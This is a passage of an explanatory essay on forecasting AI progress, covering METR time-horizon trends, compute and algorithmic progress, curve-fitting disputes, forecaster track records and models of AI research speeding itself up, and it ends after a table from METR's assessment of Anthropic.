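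So far, time horizons have grown faster than either projection. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (95 per cent range 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR has few tasks that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that measurement had become harder still by November.

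These results cast doubt on the assumption that the past trend was constant, though they do not test the projected slowdown, since compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028 in OpenAI's forecasts. METR's David Rein said in September 2025, in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, that a doubling time of four months had fitted the data since 2024 better than one of seven months, though he had little confidence in a fit to so few models. If growth in the time horizon is strictly proportional to growth in compute, such a speed-up would require compute growth to rise from fivefold to about 17-fold a year, and Epoch AI's figures for training compute show nothing like that.

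A change in methods is a more likely explanation. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Reasoning training also used little compute at first, so companies could increase the compute for it much faster than their total compute. If that contributed to the faster progress, some of the extra speed will disappear once reasoning training takes up a large share of the total.

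Faster growth would also shorten the projected delay. A working month is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings from 12 hours. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in the spring of 2028. At four months per doubling, it would reach them in the spring of 2027. In either case, most or all of those doublings would come before growth in OpenAI's compute was due to slow.

### Compute or researchers

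The model's conclusion depends most on the assumption that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Steady past growth can't confirm this, for the same reason it can't distinguish Moore's law from Wright's. If compute and methods both improve at constant rates, the data look the same whether more compute causes the better methods or the methods improve independently.

The two possibilities lead to quite different forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues calculate from their estimate of γ that methods have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, though this figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 to 37. If compute growth halves and methods depend on experimental compute, their growth rate halves too, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. If methods still improve 3.5-fold a year despite the slowdown in compute, the time horizon doubles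 about every nine and a half months.

Researchers must matter somewhat, because someone has to think of the experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace *E* in the ideas equation with *E*^(1−α)*L*^α, where *L* is research labour and α is its weight. They set α at 0.67, giving labour more weight than compute, and assume OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60 per cent a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because compute has been growing so much faster than staff that it accounts for most of the growth even with a lower weight.

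That calculation assumes that people do the research. If AI did it, the supply of research labour could grow much faster than 60 per cent a year. The original equation excludes by assumption the possibility that AI could speed up its own progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts hold only until that begins.

The labour version gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose AI takes over all the research, and the amount it does rises in proportion to effective compute. Substituting *AE* for *L* gives

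d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β+αλ)*E*^λ,

and the growth rate of *A* settles at (λ/β)/(1 − αλ/β) times that of compute. With the same estimates, this is 2.6 times instead of 0.95. The time horizon would then grow nearly as fast as it does now even if compute growth halved. It would still stop growing in the long run if compute stopped, because αλ/β is about 0.64. Above one, algorithmic progress would speed itself up even on a fixed number of chips. That would require λ/β to be about 1.5 or more, and the estimate of 0.95 comes from a single company.

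### Measuring algorithmic progress

Measuring directly how fast methods improve, and why, would settle much of this. The best-known attempt is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next word, then fitted an equation in which errors fall as models get larger, as they train on more text, and as the years pass. The effect of the years is its estimate of algorithmic progress. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

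At that rate, better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. A second estimate, based on comparing pairs of models, attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scale (larger models and more text) and the rest to better methods. But nobody had directly observed an effect as large as 22,000-fold. Ho and Besiroglu's team also warned that companies had introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which made their effects hard to separate, and that some methods might help only at large scale.

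Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models and removing improvements introduced since 2017 to see how much computing power each one saved. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the improvements reduced it by only about a factor of eight for the smallest models.

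The transformer saved more compute at larger scales. Compared with the LSTM, the design it replaced, it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of large training runs in 2023, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total reduction of about 3,360 times since 2012. The transformer and the better balance, whose savings both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of that total in logarithmic terms.

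Gundlach and colleagues also show that a measured rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose a company finds a design that halves the compute a transformer needs, then invents nothing more but trains that design with four times as much compute every year. Its methods stay twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer, so by that measure there is no further progress. But their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute.

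These results support Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion for a different reason. In their equation, researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to new methods. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, compute also makes existing methods more valuable, so slower growth in compute would reduce the gains from those methods. It could also slow discovery, since an idea that works only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment.

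However, the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and covers only part of the improvement in training data. Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and that changing some standard assumptions could alter estimates by nearly a factor of ten. For example, GPT-2 was trained mainly on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while by 2025 public collections drew on the whole web, filtered by classifiers trained to select the most useful pages. If better data is the main cause, progress depends partly on finding or paying for more of it, which neither version of the ideas equation includes.

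### What falling prices measure

The price of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than these estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

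This is the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train one. The price also falls when chips improve or when companies accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall by 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new, and half as fast two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When it included only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the fall in hardware prices, it attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms.

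Even a threefold improvement in running costs may not continue if training compute stops growing. Companies often train small, cheap models on the answers of large, expensive ones, so some of the saving depends on someone first paying to train the large model.

### Chinese developers under export controls

American export controls come close to a natural experiment. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which has reduced the compute available to Chinese developers for reasons other than a slowdown in their own progress. The estimates from Whitfill and colleagues imply how far behind Chinese developers should be.

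Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leaders' compute, and its compute grows as fast as theirs. If it must discover all its own methods, its time horizon should be about an eighth of theirs. That is a lag of about 20 months if time horizons double every seven months, or 12 months if they double every four. If it can copy the leaders' methods, its time horizon should be about a third of theirs, and the lag falls to 11 months or six. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, which is closer to the lag the model predicts for a developer that can copy.

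DeepSeek shows how much compute a developer can save when its supply is limited. In December 2024 the Chinese company released V3, which it had trained with about a tenth of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 did better on most benchmarks. Algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 in five months. But Meta had chosen a simple design that took a lot of compute to train, so the comparison exaggerates how far DeepSeek was ahead of the best methods of the time.

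The experiment is also poorly controlled. According to Epoch AI, trade data suggest that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, which is also roughly equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad and train their models on the answers of American ones.

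The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about how much compute matters, but its trend would be more informative. If Chinese compute grew more slowly than American compute for several years and the gap did not widen, that would cast serious doubt on the model, unless copying had become easier. If the gap widened steadily, that would be good evidence that AI's pace depends on compute.

### Is progress linear?

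Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that AI progress is more accurately called linear than exponential. In Nesov's view, capability rises with the logarithm of the resources put into it. Because those resources have grown exponentially, capability has risen by about the same amount each year. If resources grow more slowly, progress slows in proportion but continues, because chips keep getting cheaper. Nesov expects progress to be about three times slower at some point after 2029 to 2032, so that gains like those of the past two and a half years would take about eight years.

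The steady rise of Epoch AI's index fits this description, and so does the exponential growth of the time horizon, which can be the same progress measured on a different scale. Nesov and Whitfill's team therefore disagree less than it seems from their use of "linear" and "exponential". Both expect the pace of progress to depend on how fast resources grow. The jump from 6 to 14 index points a year is hard for both to explain, because the growth of total compute did not speed up to match.

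Some critics reply that the effects of progress are exponential, because each step in capability adds more economic value than the last. Nesov answers that the economic value of any new technology grows exponentially at first, as more people adopt it. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how AI capability responds to computing power.

### Is the trend mostly about data?

In May 2026 Oliver Sourbut proposed an explanation for why time horizons grow. He treats a long task as a series of subtasks and supposes that the AI has the same small chance *P* of failing at each one. Its chance of completing all *n* subtasks is then (1 − *P*)^*n*, which falls to one half when *n* is about 0.69/*P*. An AI that fails at 2 per cent of subtasks has an even chance of completing a task with about 34 of them, and one that fails at 1 per cent has an even chance with about 69. The time horizon therefore doubles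 whenever the failure rate halves.

Sourbut's best guess is that the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, which has grown exponentially. He is uncertain about this, but it would explain why time horizons are much shorter for operating a computer by sight than for writing software, where AI has had far more training. If he is right, training on software and mathematics will not help much with medical research or robotics.

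METR's results only partly fit the theory. With a constant failure rate, the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability should be about a third of the horizon at 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues found it was only a sixth to a quarter. A constant failure rate also implies that 30-minute tasks are much harder than 2-minute ones, but Nguyen and Fithian found hardly any difference. Some tasks are probably much harder than others of the same length, so counting subtasks is not enough to predict how difficult a task will be.

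For software, the theory gives nearly the same forecast as the compute model. Developers can generate new practice problems and check the answers automatically, but this takes compute. Sourbut estimates that developers have recently increased this kind of training about tenfold a year and will soon have to slow to about fourfold, then eventually to about 1.5-fold as better chips become the main source of growth. He therefore expects growth in time horizons to slow fairly soon.

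The forecasts differ more for work that a computer cannot check, where someone has to collect examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to gather. It concludes that a shortage of examples would slow AI's progress but not stop it from accelerating.

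### Do longer time horizons cost more to run?

The compute model counts the compute used for training and experiments, but not the compute an AI uses while it works. AI agents can now reason for longer, try several approaches and check their results, so some of the growth in time horizons may come from using more compute on each task. METR usually lets a model work until further effort stops helping, so its headline figures measure what a model can do with almost no limit on cost.

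A chart METR published with its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how time horizons rise with spending. The human experts cost about $120 an hour. At their lowest, the models' costs per hour of human work replaced were about $40 for o3 and 40 cents for Grok 4. But costs rose steeply as tasks neared the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost about $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Because a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, each success there costs about twice as much as each attempt.

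Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which suggests that companies achieved part of the growth by spending more to run the models. However, the chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from that of an older model, so the true costs may be several times lower. On AXRP, Rein said that the agents METR tested were still at least ten times cheaper than human experts on longer tasks, though he expected very long tasks to become expensive.

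High running costs may delay the practical use of long time horizons more than prevent it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs ten times too much today will be affordable in about 11 months. But Roodman and Bye measured that decline on exam questions, puzzles and games. Prices may fall more slowly for work that takes an agent days, especially if a person has to check the result.

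## What the shape of the AI curve can show

If AI's progress depends on compute, it should slow when compute grows more slowly. So far, progress on most measures has sped up. Forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace will last. In early 2026, two teams fitted curves to much the same measurements and reached opposite conclusions.

### The measured trend

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares that trend with new measurements of 14 models on a larger set of tasks.

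| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, new 228 tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On either set of tasks, the most recent models have the shortest doubling time, about three to three and a half months. (For the period since 2019, METR combined the new measurements with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

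Some of the difference between the two sets comes from the tasks. Adding 73 tasks and dropping 15 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The line became steeper because the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent on the new set, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR considers the new set better but thinks its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

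Estimates for short periods are also fragile because they depend on so few models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for 2024 and 2025 combined, using the original tasks.

Newer models are harder to measure. The larger set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of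 the designs useful. The latest evidence for exponential growth therefore comes mainly from work that a computer can check.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

A line fitted to the last few models can be steeper than the earlier trend by chance. To test whether the speed-up was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted the performance of later models. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

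Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant pace. Another consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Most of the rest bent upward, and the most extreme was a hyperbola,

*y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*),

which reaches infinity at the date *t*₀. Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line on that measure already means exponential growth, and a curve that bends upward means growth faster than exponential.

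For the time horizon, Epoch AI fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024, forecast the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This makes a complicated curve less likely to rank first just by fitting random variation in past results, because that variation does not help it predict new ones.

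On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not specially trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

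The test is good evidence of a speed-up in programming and mathematics. It doesn't show whether progress has settled at a new constant pace or is still accelerating, because several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. It also doesn't rule out a plateau, because none of the eight curves levels off toward a ceiling. One, a line with a single bend, could have bent downward.

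### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

Two months earlier, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, had fitted a curve that does level off. They took METR's original measurements of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted the sigmoid

*h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂),

where *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. Halfway to the ceiling is the inflection point, after which the time horizon gains fewer minutes each month. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

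Ge and colleagues' sigmoid typically missed the measured time horizons by about five minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But they fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second time horizon by a factor of 100 is an error of only about three minutes, while a 10 per cent error on a three-hour time horizon is 18 minutes. The sigmoid therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them.

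They also proposed a reason to expect a plateau, in the form of a model with two parts:

*h* = γ₁*b*(*d*)[1 + γ₂*r*(*d*)].

Here *b* is the ability a model gets from its size and training data, *r* is what reasoning adds (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both *b* and *r* follow sigmoids. Because the equation multiplies them, *r* can rise quickly as *b* levels off, and the total can still look exponential. For example, if three technologies each improve by 20 per cent a year, their product grows by 73 per cent a year. Growth falls to 44 per cent when one levels off, to 20 per cent when a second does, and to zero when the third does. Exponential progress can continue only if researchers keep finding new technologies to replace the old ones.

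With METR's data, the two-part model puts the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that a plateau was as consistent with the data as continued growth, and did not claim that a plateau would happen.

The single sigmoid failed almost at once. On METR's original tasks, the best models had time horizons of about an hour and a half in April 2025 and just over two hours in August, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of about four hours. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it now estimates at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of that estimate's range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. Ge and colleagues did not include Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR had published an estimate of nearly five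 hours in December, though with a very wide range.

The two-part model allows more growth and is harder to test. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, it would reach about seven hours in July 2026. Reasoning would then be about halfway to its ceiling, so the time horizon could roughly double again, to about 14 hours, and the base might add a little more. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly that high in February, but it is very uncertain. METR's November results are evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

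### Plateaus predicted too early

Astral Codex Ten's "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" ranks the Wharton School team's sigmoid first, the energy agency's solar forecasts second, and the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates third. The UN has repeatedly forecast that the decline would slow, but birth rates have kept falling at the same pace. The decline may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. Both the UN and the energy agency correctly assumed that the trend would end some day, but they had too little reason to expect it to end at the times they forecast.

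People have also announced the end of AI progress several times. *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) traces the phrase in its title to a March 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published a year before GPT-4 came out. In late 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, press reports again suggested that progress was slowing.

Marcus calls the opposite mistake, extrapolating a baby's early weight gain, the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. Nobody makes this forecast about a real baby because everyone knows roughly how big people get, which a chart of the baby's first three months would not show. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where the growth of AI must stop.

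Neither kind of example shows which mistake is more common, because Alexander chose cases where the plateau came late, and Marcus's baby is a case where it obviously comes early. To estimate the odds, a forecaster would need trends chosen without knowing how they turned out.

### A scale without a natural unit

Epidemiologists can count cases, and 200 cases are twice as many as 100, but AI capability has no such unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that anyone who says AI is improving exponentially, or that its progress is stalling, needs an interval scale, on which every step represents the same amount of change. The Celsius scale is one, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is.

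Suppose four models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. The time horizons grow exponentially. If a researcher instead counts how many doublings above one minute each model has reached, the scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and progress is linear. Taking the base-2 logarithm of those scores gives 1, 2, about 2.6 and 3, and progress seems to be slowing. The models' abilities and their order are the same on all three scales.

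A sudden change of pace survives a change of scale better than a gradual bend does. If *y* is the original measure and *f* is any smooth rescaling of it, the slope on the new scale is

*f*′(*y*) × d*y*/d*t*.

Rescaling a score from *y* to *f*(*y*) multiplies its slope by *f*′(*y*). This factor is almost the same just before and just after a break, so it cancels when one slope is divided by the other. If the pace suddenly triples on one scale, it triples on every smooth rescaling. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with reasoning models is therefore more secure than any claim that growth is exponential. But models come out months apart, so a scale that stretches one range of ability and squeezes another could still produce what looks like a break.

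The time-horizon scale is stretched in this way between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found little change in difficulty. Even if ability rose steadily, time horizons would rise quickly through that range and then slow down. In METR's new measurements, growth sped up after the models had left that range. The time horizon doubled about every 174 days as it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then doubled about every 113 days, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The individual estimates are uncertain, but the stretched scale probably does not explain the speed-up, because it would have produced a slowdown.

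The time-horizon scale may be a worse measure of ability for very long tasks. Cotra points out that one person usually has to do an hour of debugging from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then complete projects of almost any length by giving the parts to copies of itself. Its time horizon would rise sharply with little improvement in its ability. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing up a large project well can take months.

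### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Forecasts that extrapolate from the test therefore depend heavily on whether it reflects ordinary work. METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. It also timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what somebody who knows the project could do.

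In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated how many times longer the forecast time horizons were than the companies' own, at 80 per cent reliability.

| Forecast time horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the capabilities index, for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
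| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimated from the index for the leading models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The bottom row implies that the companies' own time horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

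Naam's critics reply that the capabilities index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the bottom row, but not the top row, which compares the same models. The index is a more serious problem, because Naam's time horizon of 26.7 hours is an estimate from index scores, not a measurement, and small errors in those scores can become large errors in hours. But with the formula from Ho and colleagues, an error in the scores would have to be nearly as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to produce a 33-fold gap by itself.

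Impossible tasks could matter more. On METR's tests, the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about a fifth of the horizon at 50 per cent. Suppose 15 per cent of workplace tasks are impossible, perhaps because the AI can't access a file it needs. It can then complete at most 85 per cent of tasks, however short they are. To succeed at 80 per cent overall, it must complete 94 per cent of the possible ones, which cuts the 80 per cent horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The 50 per cent horizon falls by only about a third.

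Comparing time horizons at 50 per cent reliability is therefore fairer. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50 per cent horizon of about two and a half hours. A forecast of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent would usually correspond to 107 to 160 hours at 50 per cent. The gap is then about 40- to 65-fold instead of 133-fold. That is still very large, so Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do unaided at work. The agents' success varied widely, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing code for running models.

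There is weaker evidence that workplace progress is slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in March its agents had completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tests, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months means that the 50 per cent horizon grew 3.4-fold, or doubled every four months, which is close to the recent benchmark trend. But researchers decide which tasks to give the agents, and they may have chosen different ones as the agents improved.

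If the gap stays constant, work inside the companies trails the benchmarks by a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the delay will keep getting longer.

### How forecasters have done

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better, but their forecasts were also too slow, as were Todd's own.

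| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

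The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

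Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, did fairly well. Events moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

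Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the new pace continued. Extrapolating the recent curve therefore succeeded, but this is less impressive than the number of forecasts suggests, because most of them tested the same judgement about whether the speed-up would last. An earlier scoring date would also have shown some forecasts to be too high. In August 2025 Greenblatt recalled having seen fairly strong arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two.

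### One speed-up, several possible causes

Measurements since 2024 show that progress in programming and mathematics sped up, but the shape of the curve does not identify the cause. Epoch AI notes that companies made several changes within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning (in which a model practises and is rewarded for success), gave models more compute for each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have made progress speed up when it did. The gains from each could also run out at different times, so forecasters who agree about the past curve can reasonably disagree about the next few years.

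Progress may have sped up again since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have since improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving its own successors.) The apparent shape of the curve depends on which models a forecaster can see. Someone who looks only at the models Anthropic has released could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but Mowshowitz argues that progress is clearly accelerating when the unreleased models are included.

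Even if the curve included every model, a speedup in it would have at least two explanations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes AI doing more of the research from research becoming easier, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. Someone who accepts the speedup but doubts that AI's own work caused it has more reason to think that research became easier. Both explanations fit the same curve, but the growth would feed itself only if AI were doing more of the research. Telling them apart takes evidence about how the research was done. METR saw such evidence at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

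## Whether AI research now speeds itself up

An AI company can use its own models to look for better algorithms. Better algorithms give it more capable models, or let it run more copies of the same model on the same chips, and those models can continue the search. If this loop is strong enough, AI's growth is self-reproducing, like an epidemic's. But improvements get harder to find, so the loop's strength depends largely on whether each one adds enough research capacity to make up for the difficulty of finding the next.

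### The threshold

Suppose for the moment that research needs only labour, *L*, and that the number of chips is fixed. In the ideas-production equation, the gain from algorithmic progress, *A*, then grows as

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β)*L*^λ,

where λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up discovery and β is how quickly discoveries get harder. If AI supplies all the labour, and doubling *A* doubles the work AI can do on the same chips, *L* is proportional to *A* and

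d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β+λ).

Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ exceeds β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* would take if β were 1 and the first took a year.

| λ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
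| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

When λ is 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that *A* would become infinite after 41 months. Something the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth before then.

The ratio λ/β works much like a reproduction number. If a company doubles its research labour once, *A* grows faster at first, then returns to its old growth rate after doubling λ/β times. When AI does the research, each doubling of *A* also doubles the research labour. If the ratio is above one, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

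The comparison fails in other respects. Infected people recover, but companies don't forget better methods. An epidemic therefore shrinks when its reproduction number is below one, whereas *A* keeps growing, but more and more slowly, when λ/β is below one. At exactly one, case numbers stay level and *A* grows exponentially. Above one, cases grow exponentially and *A* grows faster than exponentially. Epidemiologists can also trace who infected whom, but nobody can trace which improvement in AI made another possible, so researchers have to infer λ/β from a company's past inputs and progress.

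AI research also needs chips for experiments, which weakens the loop. The estimated ratio for OpenAI is only about 0.64, even if AI does all the work. A loop this weak can't sustain exponential growth by itself, but it can amplify growth from added compute, much as falling prices amplified the effect of solar subsidies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about the loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the assessment's figures. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside the company. The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly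 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
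| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

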